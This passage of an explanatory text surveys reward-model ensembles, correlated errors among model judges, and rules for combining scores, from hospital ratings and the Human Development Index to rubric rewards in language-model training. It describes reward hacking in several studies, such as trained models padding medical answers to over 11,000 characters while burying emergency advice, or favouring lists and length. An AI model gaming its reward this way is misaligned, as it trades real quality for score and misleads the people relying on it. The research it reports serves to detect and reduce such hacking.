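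The system also has a financial override, which bars any trust that runs a deficit from the top two groups, however good its care. This gives balancing the budget far more weight than its share of the average, but only for trusts that would otherwise qualify for those groups. Such a trust might postpone maintenance or leave posts empty to avoid a deficit, and this won't lower its position as long as the effects appear slowly or in work that the tables do not cover.

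## Using several evaluators: reward-model ensembles

A reward-model ensemble uses several separate reward models to score the overall quality of the same answer, much as several examiners might mark the same essay. If one model gives the answer 9 out of 10 and another gives it 4, at least one is wrong, and combining the scores can reduce the error. A balanced scorecard measures different things, such as waiting times, safety and finances, so both measures may be right when a hospital's waits improve while its safety record worsens.

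Developers can also train with separate rewards for different qualities, which is closer to a scorecard. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found that merging such rewards into one number can steer training towards the easiest ones. Ensembles avoid this problem because their members all measure the same thing. But neither a scorecard nor an ensemble corrects an error that all its measures share. For example, if five reward models all give flattery high scores, their average will too.

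### Building an ensemble and combining its scores

The members have to differ, or they will all make the same mistakes. The way to vary them with the least compute is to fine-tune several copies of one pretrained language model on the same human comparisons, with a different random seed for each. The seed sets the order of the training data and the starting values of the layer that produces the score. Pretraining each member separately also varies them, but takes more compute.

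The scores also need a common scale. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt, so one model might score the answers to a question around 2 and another around 50. The lowest score would then always come from the first model.

The table compares three ways to combine the scores of five imaginary reward models. The last column subtracts half the variance of the scores. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean.

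| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fairly good | 6, 6, 7, 7, 6 | 6.4 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Poor, but exploits one model | 5, 5, 5, 5, 13 | 6.6 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Excellent but unusual | 4, 9, 10, 9, 8 | 8.0 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Poor, but exploits a shared flaw | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

Averaging the scores relies on the members' errors being unrelated and roughly cancelling, so one badly wrong member can distort the result, as in the second row. Taking the lowest score requires only that at least one member does not overrate the answer, but a single low score can put an excellent answer below an ordinary one. The penalty relies on members disagreeing where they are wrong, and it also ranks the excellent answer below the ordinary one. None of the three rules catches the last answer.

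### The first experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules with the gold-model method that Gao and colleagues had introduced. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on its labels. The models in each ensemble differed only in their random seed. Human raters often disagree, so the researchers also ran the experiments with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong.

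In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. Selecting answers by the ensemble's lowest score, or with a penalty for disagreement among its models, led to no overoptimization, while selecting by the mean score led to some when the labels were noisy.

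In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with β = 0.01, prevented the remaining overoptimization without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which made the final policy considerably worse. The two remedies work well together because a better reward model lets the developer use a weaker penalty.

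The added label errors were random, so they gave the members no consistent wrong preference to learn, whereas human raters who all like long answers would give them one. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used data labelled by people and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version five times. This gave them 25 reward models of each size for every task. Some of their ensembles combined five models with different pretraining, and others combined five that differed only in fine-tuning.

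The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar text but diverged on the text that optimization favours. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. The human labels evidently did not determine how to score less familiar text, so each model scored it differently.

The researchers measured success by how often a larger reward model rated the selected answer above one from the reference policy. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest single reward models had an average win rate of 85.3%. Averaging the scores of five models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and averaging those of five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. The mean was usually the best or nearly the best rule for combining scores, although more cautious rules did slightly better when the reward models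 were small.

During reinforcement learning, the larger model's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles whose members had different pretraining. However, the larger model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble members. A second evaluator, PaLM 2, which was not trained on those comparisons, detected more reward hacking.

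### Faults that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues identified several hacks that their ensembles did not prevent:

- A chatbot trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists, and raters had preferred them no more often than they rejected them.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. The longest passage copied from the post also doubled.
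- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that gives no numbers cannot get one wrong.

Training against any single member of the ensemble tended to produce the same habits, so the members' scores differed little. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles show uncertainty well for borderline answers but poorly for answers far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. For example, raters had slightly preferred longer summaries at ordinary lengths, and every reward model seems to have extrapolated this preference to summaries far longer than any the raters had seen.

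### How many judges a panel is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble can help when its members share errors. They treat each member's score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Their paper is a preprint from August 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

They begin with an established formula from survey statistics. Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If J judges have equally large errors, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent judges:

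effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

| Correlation ρ | 5 judges count as | 100 judges count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding 95 judges to a panel of five achieves less than adding one independent judge would.

Real panels have correlations in this range. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to classify the logical relationship between two sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have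 reached about 94%. Two more elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap on any of four datasets. A third closed about 21% on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, which might make the models look more alike than they are. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

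Choosing models from different companies does not solve the problem of shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, but also among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A developer who replaces weak judges with strong ones may therefore gain accuracy but end up with judges whose errors are more alike. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most closely correlated pairs came from two different companies.

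*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to only 3.51 independent ones, and that judges from the same family were no more alike than judges from different families. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. This supports Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that changing the fine-tuning seed adds little variety. A developer should measure the correlation on the kind of answers the policy produces instead of inferring it from the models' names. The same caution applies to the three-model panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used to detect exploitation.

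### Why agreement proves little

Afrin and Shihab also show why agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. Part of each judge's error is its own, and part is common to all the judges. Averaging shrinks the individual parts but leaves the common part untouched. Disagreement reveals only the individual parts, because a common error moves every score by the same amount and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. If each judge's error has variance σ², then

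variance of the average's error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

average disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J

Suppose five judges each have an error variance of 1. If the correlation between their errors rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the panel looks more reliable because average disagreement falls from 0.64 to 0.16. But the error variance of their average score rises from 0.36 to 0.84, so the panel is less accurate.

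If all five judges score an answer 8, the answer may be worth 8, or it may be worth 5 and every judge may have overrated it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so no statistic computed from the scores alone can distinguish them without further assumptions. Low disagreement therefore does not show whether the judges share an error, and high disagreement can be harmless if their separate mistakes cancel in the average.

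### How searching magnifies the remaining error

Picking the highest-scoring of many answers favours those that the judges overrated, so even a small average error can matter. Afrin and Shihab put a ceiling on this overstatement, meaning the selected answer's score minus its true quality. If the developer searches K candidates and v is the variance of the combined score's error, then

average overstatement ≤ √(2 × v × log K)

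The formula uses natural logarithms and assumes that large errors are at least as rare as in a bell curve with variance v. It leaves out any fixed amount by which the judges overrate every answer to a prompt, because that amount does not affect which answer wins. On average, the winner's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the ceiling.

The table gives the ceiling for judges with an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5.

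| Judges | 32 candidates | 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 2.88 |
| 100 | 1.87 | 2.65 |

Squaring the number of candidates raises the ceiling on overstatement by only 41%, but this can still outweigh the benefit of adding judges. For example, searching 1,024 candidates with five judges permits more overstatement than searching 32 with one.

The actual overstatement may be much smaller than the ceiling. In simulations with bell-curve errors, it averaged at most 56% of the ceiling. The ceiling also depends on the errors keeping the same distribution throughout the search. Reinforcement learning can break this condition by moving the policy towards answers that the judges score wrongly, so the ceiling applies better to best-of-n sampling than to training.

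### Why one outside check is not enough

To measure a shared error, a developer needs an anchor, an estimate of quality from outside the ensemble, such as an expert's grade. Subtracting the anchor's score from the ensemble's gives the ensemble's error only if the anchor is accurate. If the expert marks an answer two points too low, every judge will appear to have overrated it by two points, so a developer with a single anchor can't distinguish noise in the anchor from an error that all the judges share.

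A second anchor can remove this noise. Let e be the ensemble's error on an answer, and let a and b be the errors of the two anchors. Measured against the anchors, the ensemble appears to be wrong by e − a and e − b. Multiplying these gives

(e − a) × (e − b) = e² − e × a − e × b + a × b

If the three errors are unrelated and each averages zero, the last three terms average to zero over many answers, leaving the average of e², which is the true error variance. Using the first anchor twice would add an a² term, which does not average to zero. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, a single very noisy anchor gave an estimate of 1.626, while two equally noisy anchors gave 0.623.

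The anchors' errors must be unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's. If both anchors and all the judges in the ensemble overrate lists, the subtraction removes that error and the ensemble looks better than it is. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate judging model. One anchor is enough if it is perfect, such as the answer key to a mathematics problem.

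### Audits with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also ran audits with five small open reward models from three families. A panel of four counted as about 1.5 judges. With 32 candidates, replacing one judge with this panel cut the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model's answers and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another's. The answers improved less, with their average shortfall from the best candidate falling from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first model and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second. This audit used a single reward model as its anchor, and noise in that model could have made the judges look more alike than they were.

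Another audit avoided that difficulty by using school mathematics problems with known answers. For each of 120 test problems, five judges chose from 32 answers by a weak language model that was right only about 3% of the time.

| Rule for choosing an answer | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, selected on other problems | 7.5% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Lowest score | 10.8% |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
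| Weighted mean that allows for correlated errors | 10.8% |

The three rules that scored 10.8% each solved only one more problem than the five-judge mean, so none was reliably better. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer available, but every rule failed to select a correct answer for most of those problems. The five-judge mean beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 5.8 points.

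The researchers also calculated a guaranteed limit on the judges' overstatement from 80 pairs of answers. The limit was valid but useless, because it was never lower than the largest error possible on the scoring scale. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs. Good anchors may be even harder to find outside subjects like mathematics. On open-ended questions, two reward models that might have served as anchors had a correlation of −0.21. Two good measures of quality should tend to rise and fall together, so at least one of these was probably poor.

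### Merging reward models into one

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to score every answer. A developer can instead average the reward models' parameters into a single model, as *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) did with six reward models for one of its comparisons. According to *PIRA* (2025), this smooths the reward and makes it more stable on unfamiliar text.

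Averaging parameters makes sense only if each parameter has a similar function in every model, which usually requires the models to start from the same pretrained network. The method therefore tends to rule out combining separately pretrained models, although ensembles of such models helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create the variety inside one reward model. They copy parts of its network into eight "experts", train these together on human preferences, and merge them again. During training, one expert contributes to every score, while the others specialize and only some of them are active at a time. The expert that is always active gets 75% of the weight in the merger.

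In tests with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the merged reward model scored answers as fast as an ordinary one, while an ensemble of four took four times as long. The researchers trained a policy with each kind of reward model and had GPT-4.1 nano compare the results. The policy trained with the best merged version won 22.0% of comparisons against the one trained with the ensemble's mean score and lost 17.6%, with the rest tied. With a merged version that had used fewer experts at a time during training, the policy won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The results therefore support the claim that merging matches the ensemble while scoring answers faster more clearly than the claim that it produces better policies.

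The merged models did not eliminate overoptimization either. Their gold scores still peaked and then fell, though they stayed well above those of an ordinary reward model. All the experts started as copies of the same network and were trained on the same preferences, so merging them cannot be expected to remove a bias they all learned from those preferences.

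## Combining scores: adding them up or requiring all of them

An ensemble combines several scores for the same quality. When the scores describe different qualities, such as a hospital's speed and its safety, the rule for combining them also determines whether good results on speed can make up for poor results on safety. This is called compensation, and each rule allows a different amount of it.

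Suppose three hospitals each have scores out of ten for speed and safety. The table shows four ways to combine each hospital's two scores. The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product.

| Speed and safety | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum | Pass mark of 5 on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Fail |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Pass |
| 5 and 4.9 | 4.95 | 4.95 | 4.9 | Fail |

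With an average or a simple sum, the first two hospitals tie. An extra point on either measure raises the combined score by the same amount, so managers have a reason to pursue whichever point is easiest to gain. With the geometric mean, the first hospital gains 1.24 by raising its safety score from 1 to 2, but only 0.16 by raising its speed score from 9 to 10. With the minimum, raising its speed score doesn't change its combined score.

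The geometric mean limits compensation without ruling it out. If the second hospital's safety score falls from 5 to 4, its speed score has to rise to 6.25 to make up for the loss, compared with 6 under the average. If safety falls to 2, speed would have to reach 12.5, which is off the scale. No other score can make up for a zero, so the result depends heavily on where the designer puts zero. If every score were ten points higher, the first two hospitals would have geometric means of 14.5 and 15 instead of 3 and 5, and the poor safety record would hardly matter.

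Requiring a pass mark of 5 on both measures stops a hospital from letting safety fall below 5 in exchange for a higher score on the other measure. But a hospital scoring 5 and 4.9 fails just like one scoring 9 and 1, which brings back the cliff edge of a threshold target and the bunching that goes with it. The hospital scoring 9 and 1 would also have to gain four points on safety before it earned anything. Using the lower of the two scores avoids the cliff edge, but one unlucky survey can determine the whole result.

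The standard guide for officials is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), published by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It compares a country that scores 21 on one indicator and 1 on three others with a country that scores 6 on all four. Both total 24, but their geometric means are 2.1 and 6. The handbook warns that weights in an added-up index set how much of one indicator makes up for a loss in another, rather than measuring importance. If safety has twice the weight of speed, for example, two points of speed make up for one lost point of safety, and a committee that thinks safety is twice as important may never have meant to allow that trade. For designers who want to rule out such trades, the handbook describes methods that compare countries in pairs and count the indicators on which each is ahead, ignoring the size of the lead.

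### The Human Development Index changes its formula

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) ranks countries by its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, gives the formulas from before and after a change in 2010:

old index = (life + schooling + income) / 3

new index = (life × schooling × income)^(1/3)

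The old formula for the Human Development Index treated health, education and income as perfect substitutes, so a country could offset any loss of life expectancy with an equal gain on the income scale. The index now uses the geometric mean, which is meant to make the three less interchangeable, according to *An Oddity in the Human Development Index* (Urzúa and Vilbert, 2024).

In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), the economist Martin Ravallion argued that the index's new formula greatly reduced the weight on long life in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that most users would not notice. He also found that the index now valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

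Because the new index multiplies the scores, the same gain in life expectancy raises it more in a country with higher scores for schooling and income. Suppose two countries both score 0.5 for life expectancy. The poor one scores 0.3 for both schooling and income, and the rich one scores 0.9 for both. If life expectancy rises to 0.55 in each, the old index rises by 0.017 in both countries. The new index rises by 0.011 in the poor country and 0.024 in the rich one. Anand prefers the old formula because he thinks a longer life should count equally for rich and poor.

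VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* describes Ravallion's test of such a formula, which is to calculate how much extra income would make up for a year less of life. Suppose a poor country scores 0.5 for life expectancy and 0.2 for income, and its life expectancy score falls to 0.45. To keep the index unchanged, its income score would have to rise by 0.05 under the old formula but only 0.022 under the new one, a geometric mean. The new formula discourages neglect of a country's weakest area but makes it easier to neglect its stronger ones. Income was the weakest area in many poor countries, so a reform meant to limit how far one score could make up for another reduced the extra income needed to offset lost years of life.

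The public argument began over Africa, when William Easterly and Laura Freschi, of New York University's Development Research Institute, used Ravallion's work to argue that the new formula made the region look worse than it should. Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, replied for the UNDP office that compiles the index, arguing that a method's soundness does not depend on which region it makes look worse. Africa's average was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one. He added that the critics had neither explained which principles they rejected nor proposed better ones. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) accepted that perfect substitution had been dubious, but showed that the new formula alone substantially lowered the scores of countries near the bottom.

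Rodríguez was right that a lower score for Africa does not discredit the formula, but this does not answer Ravallion's complaint about the exchange rates within it. Ravallion later proposed an alternative index. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that his index has more sensible trade-offs while the UNDP's produces more sensible rankings, and shows how to build an index with sensible trade-offs and rankings. The dispute is about what the formula implies, and offers no evidence that the formula led any government to change its health or education policy.

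### Better coverage and worse medical answers

Reinforcement learning puts much more pressure on a combination rule than a country ranking does. Developers who train on rubrics usually add up the weighted criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests how this affects medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions with checklists that typically had 20 to 30 criteria. Each of the three training runs used a different random seed and lasted 300 steps, without a KL penalty.

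They then scored the results in two ways on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each question's own detailed criteria, so it resembles the reward. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and training never used, such as whether the answer clearly states that the patient needs emergency care. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In a model twice the size, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

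The trained model wrote answers about four times as long as before. When told only that a baby had a fever, it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury its advice about seeking care.

A sum encourages this because an answer earns points for each criterion separately, however easy the criterion is to meet. Deciding correctly whether a patient needs an ambulance may earn no more than a reminder to drink water. The researchers measured this incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending an unnecessary, risky test did not lower it at all. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the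 reward by about one point, so only the first result clearly exceeds the noise. A developer can run this check on any rubric before paying for training.

### Testing other explanations

The researchers varied the training to see which changes would restore appropriate answers. The first row shows the model before training.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
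|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Added up, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Added up, with critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Added up, KL penalty with β = 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Added up, KL penalty with β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
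| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely changed their appropriateness, so excess length cannot be the whole explanation. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test does not show what would happen if answers were really short. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the points for formatting and duplicates did not help either.

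A weak KL penalty removed most of the gain in coverage without restoring appropriateness. A stronger penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but the model learned little and its answers resembled the untrained model's. The penalty worked better with grouped criteria. With the rewritten groups and β = 0.01, the model scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, keeping nearly half of its gain in coverage and losing only six points of appropriateness.

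When the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate a published set of good answers instead of using reinforcement learning, appropriateness rose to 66.3, so the training questions were not the problem. Light selection by a rubric also need not make answers worse, since each of those answers had the highest rubric score of six candidates. But the answers may have been better than anything the small model could write. The fine-tuned model also did worse on two tests of medical and scientific knowledge.

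### Requiring related criteria together

The remedy in the study sorts the criteria into between two and five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency, investigating the problem and deciding what the patient should do next. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

reward = (total weight of the groups that the answer meets in full) / (total weight of all groups)

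A language model also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes an answer fail the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. Without these clauses, an answer that met every criterion in a group could pass even if it also recommended a dangerous test. In the editing experiment, adding an unnecessary test lowered the score by 5.8 points under this reward.

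Grouping criteria so that the model must meet all of them changes which improvements raise its score most. Suppose three criteria are worth a point each, and the model's chances of meeting them are independent. Under a sum, raising the chance of meeting one criterion by ten percentage points always adds 0.1 points on average. In an all-or-nothing group worth three points, it adds 0.24 points if the model meets each of the others 90% of the time, but only 0.003 if it meets each of them 10% of the time. Meeting an easy criterion therefore adds almost nothing if the model usually fails the rest of the group. However, the model also gains little from its first improvements on a group that it finds hard, much as an unreachable target may discourage a hospital.

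The rewritten groups with failure clauses raised appropriateness to 36.8, which is 10.8 points higher than the sum but still far below the untrained model's 54.1. They also raised coverage. It is doubtful that the all-or-nothing rule itself caused the improvement, because a version that gave each group partial credit scored 36.3, and having the judge read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10 worked just as well. The researchers conclude only that developers should avoid scoring each criterion alone and adding up the results.

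Appropriateness also rose, to 34.2 with a sum and 43.1 with the rewritten groups, when the researchers added a criterion requiring the model to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. They do not count this criterion as part of their method, because it covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. Still, the result suggests that the faulty sum and the gaps in the checklist each caused part of the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed a similar decline to such gaps alone.

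No combination rule can catch a bad answer that meets every criterion. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such answers before training begins. One language model tries to write a poor answer that earns full marks, and another revises the rubric until that answer loses marks. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the original rubric checks only the capital. On nine sets of paired answers, the revised rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a language model wrote in one attempt. This fills gaps in the rubric, but the final score is still a sum, so high marks on some criteria can still offset low marks on others.

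### Why compensation survives between groups

Meeting some criteria in a group can't make up for missing another in the same group, but one group can still make up for another because the reward adds the groups together. Suppose a rubric has three groups of three criteria, each worth one point, and the first group deals with emergencies. One answer omits the advice to call an ambulance but meets the other eight criteria. Another gives that advice but misses a minor criterion in each of the other two groups. The first answer scores higher because it fails only one group, while the second fails two.

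| Answer | Criteria added up | All-or-nothing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Omits the ambulance | 8 out of 9 | 6 out of 9 |
| Misses two minor points | 7 out of 9 | 3 out of 9 |

Grouping makes the ranking worse here. The second answer loses credit for two whole groups over minor points, while the first loses credit for only one over a potentially fatal mistake. A designer could give no credit unless an answer passes the emergency group, much as a trust could not earn a high star rating if it failed its key targets.

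In the experiment, adding material still earned points in any group it helped to complete, and the grouped model's answers remained more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Merging all the groups into one would end compensation completely. The researchers tried this with a single rewritten description, which matched the separate groups on appropriateness but had lower coverage. The training method compares eight answers to the same question, and in about two-thirds of these comparisons all eight now received the same reward, so the model could learn nothing from them.

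All these scores depend on the judging model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It agreed with physicians slightly less than the average physician did. With a second judge, from the same family as the judge used in training, the measured loss of appropriateness was 8 points instead of 28. A third, from another company, ranked the models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek but gave much lower scores. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size.

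Compensation also did less damage outside medicine. On a different measure of appropriateness, training on added-up criteria lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general conversation, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions that rewards breadth, the sum did slightly better than the rewritten groups. Allowing compensation makes sense when one good point can replace another.

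### Making answers compete on each quality

Another way to change the trade-offs is to stop the qualities with the most criteria from dominating the total. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the criteria used to score a chatbot into five dimensions, such as reasoning and communication style. As the total score rose during training, the dimensions with most of the weight improved, but communication style stagnated and the score on criteria about conciseness fell.

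Their remedy compares several answers to the same question. For each dimension, it measures how many standard deviations each answer is above or below the group's average, then averages these results across dimensions with equal weights. Suppose reasoning has 90% of a rubric's weight and style has 10%. The table shows the share of criteria that each of three answers meets.

| Answer | Reasoning | Style | Weighted total | Equal competition |
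|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.00 |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | +0.61 |
| C | 70% | 50% | 68% | −0.61 |

The weighted total favours answer A, which has slightly better reasoning but poor style, while equal competition favours answer B. Even under equal competition, A's better reasoning partly makes up for its poor style, so the method changes how much one quality can offset another but does not prevent it.

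Standardizing each answer's scores against those of the other answers matters as much as weighting the dimensions equally. When Xia and colleagues averaged the five raw scores, the chatbot did 2.65 points worse on the Arena-Hard benchmark than with the ordinary total. They explain that the dimensions with the widest spread of scores dominated the average. With standardized scores, the chatbot did 5.05 points better than with the ordinary total. Its answers were also shorter by the end of training, at about 4,500 characters compared with 5,200, but answers kept getting longer under both rewards.

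### Leaving out criteria at random

A developer can also keep adding up the scores but vary which criteria count. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) omits a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step. The same criteria apply to all the answers to a question, so the comparison between them stays fair. A habit that satisfies one easy criterion adds nothing to the reward when that criterion is omitted.

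Randomly omitting criteria does not change which answers score highest on average, but it adds more noise to leads that depend on fewer criteria. Omitting half the criteria halves every answer's expected lead over its rivals, and training rescales the rewards anyway. Suppose one answer leads by four points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. Both keep an average lead of two points, but the first loses its whole lead half the time and the second only one time in sixteen. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion, though they call this an intuition and not an established mechanism.

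They trained models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and checked them with a stronger judge than the one used in training. Without omission, the largest model's medical score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell while the training judge's score kept rising. Omitting half the criteria hardly changed the peak but made the decline smaller. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the score was 2.0 points higher in medicine and 7.0 points higher in science than without omission. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without omission. Omitting 60% of the criteria in medicine did slightly worse than omitting none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

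Nearly every result comes from a single run and may not be reliable. The researchers repeated only one setting, omitting half the criteria for the medical model with 4 billion parameters. This raised the score from 23.2% to 26.2% in one run, the largest gain in medicine, but the score was 23.1% in the other.

Many rubrics contain overlapping criteria, which weakens the method. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of omission, all three are omitted together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and omitted whole groups. This gave scores between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than omitting criteria separately. The 2.8-point gain came from one of two pairs of runs in the medical setting. In the other pair, omitting criteria separately scored 1.1 points higher.

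Xia and colleagues compared random omission with their own method on a 4-billion-parameter model. The table shows average scores late in training.

| Reward | Arena-Hard, chat | ResearchQA, science | GPQA Diamond, science | HealthBench, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria added up | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| 30% omitted at random | 68.7 | 81.8 | 43.9 | 55.5 |
| 50% omitted at random | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
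| Equal competition | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

Both methods beat the plain sum on all four benchmarks, which gives random omission useful support from a separate group of researchers. Equal competition did best in chat and science, where a few dimensions held most of the weight. In medicine, the weights were more even and the two methods did equally well. The large gain on GPQA Diamond is the least certain, because that benchmark has only 198 questions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that three runs of the same method differed by up to 8.6 points on it.

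The medical column does not show whether either method would prevent the decline in appropriateness. HealthBench's main score is the coverage measure, which rose in the September study while the advice became less appropriate. Neither group of researchers reported scores on the physicians' held-out criteria.

### Unpredictable weights for people and for models

In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, the economists Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) study a similar idea for employees. They model an agent with two tasks who knows which one is easier, while the principal does not. An agent who knows how much each task pays has a reason to concentrate on the easier one. The principal can discourage this by keeping the agent unsure which task will earn more.

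This works because the agent dislikes risk. Suppose an employer pays for only one of two scores, chosen by coin toss after the work is done. An employee with scores of 9 and 1 receives either 9 or 1, while an employee with 5 and 5 receives 5 for certain. The average is 5 in both cases, but a cautious person would prefer the certain payment. If the employee values each doubling of pay equally, the gamble is worth the same as a certain payment of 3, which is the geometric mean of 9 and 1. For that employee, choosing between the two measures at random discourages imbalance just as much as paying the geometric mean would.

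Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward without any such aversion to risk, so an even gamble between 9 and 1 is as good as a certain 5. If randomly omitting criteria helps a model, it must help in some other way, such as through the noise that Yang and colleagues describe. To get the effect in the economic model, a developer could reward the geometric mean of the scores directly, but none of the three studies of rubric training tested that rule.

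Employees bear the extra risk, and an employer may need to pay them more to accept it. Ederer and colleagues identify conditions in which the benefit outweighs this cost, and even some in which the agent's private knowledge no longer leaves the principal worse off. In public bodies, managers who do not know the weights may also suspect favouritism, as the bank employees did when their supervisors chose the weights. A regulator could publish the possible weights in advance and draw one set in public at the end of the year. That would rule out favouritism, but a well-run hospital could still lose its rating to an unlucky draw.

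## Choosing a remedy and setting its strength

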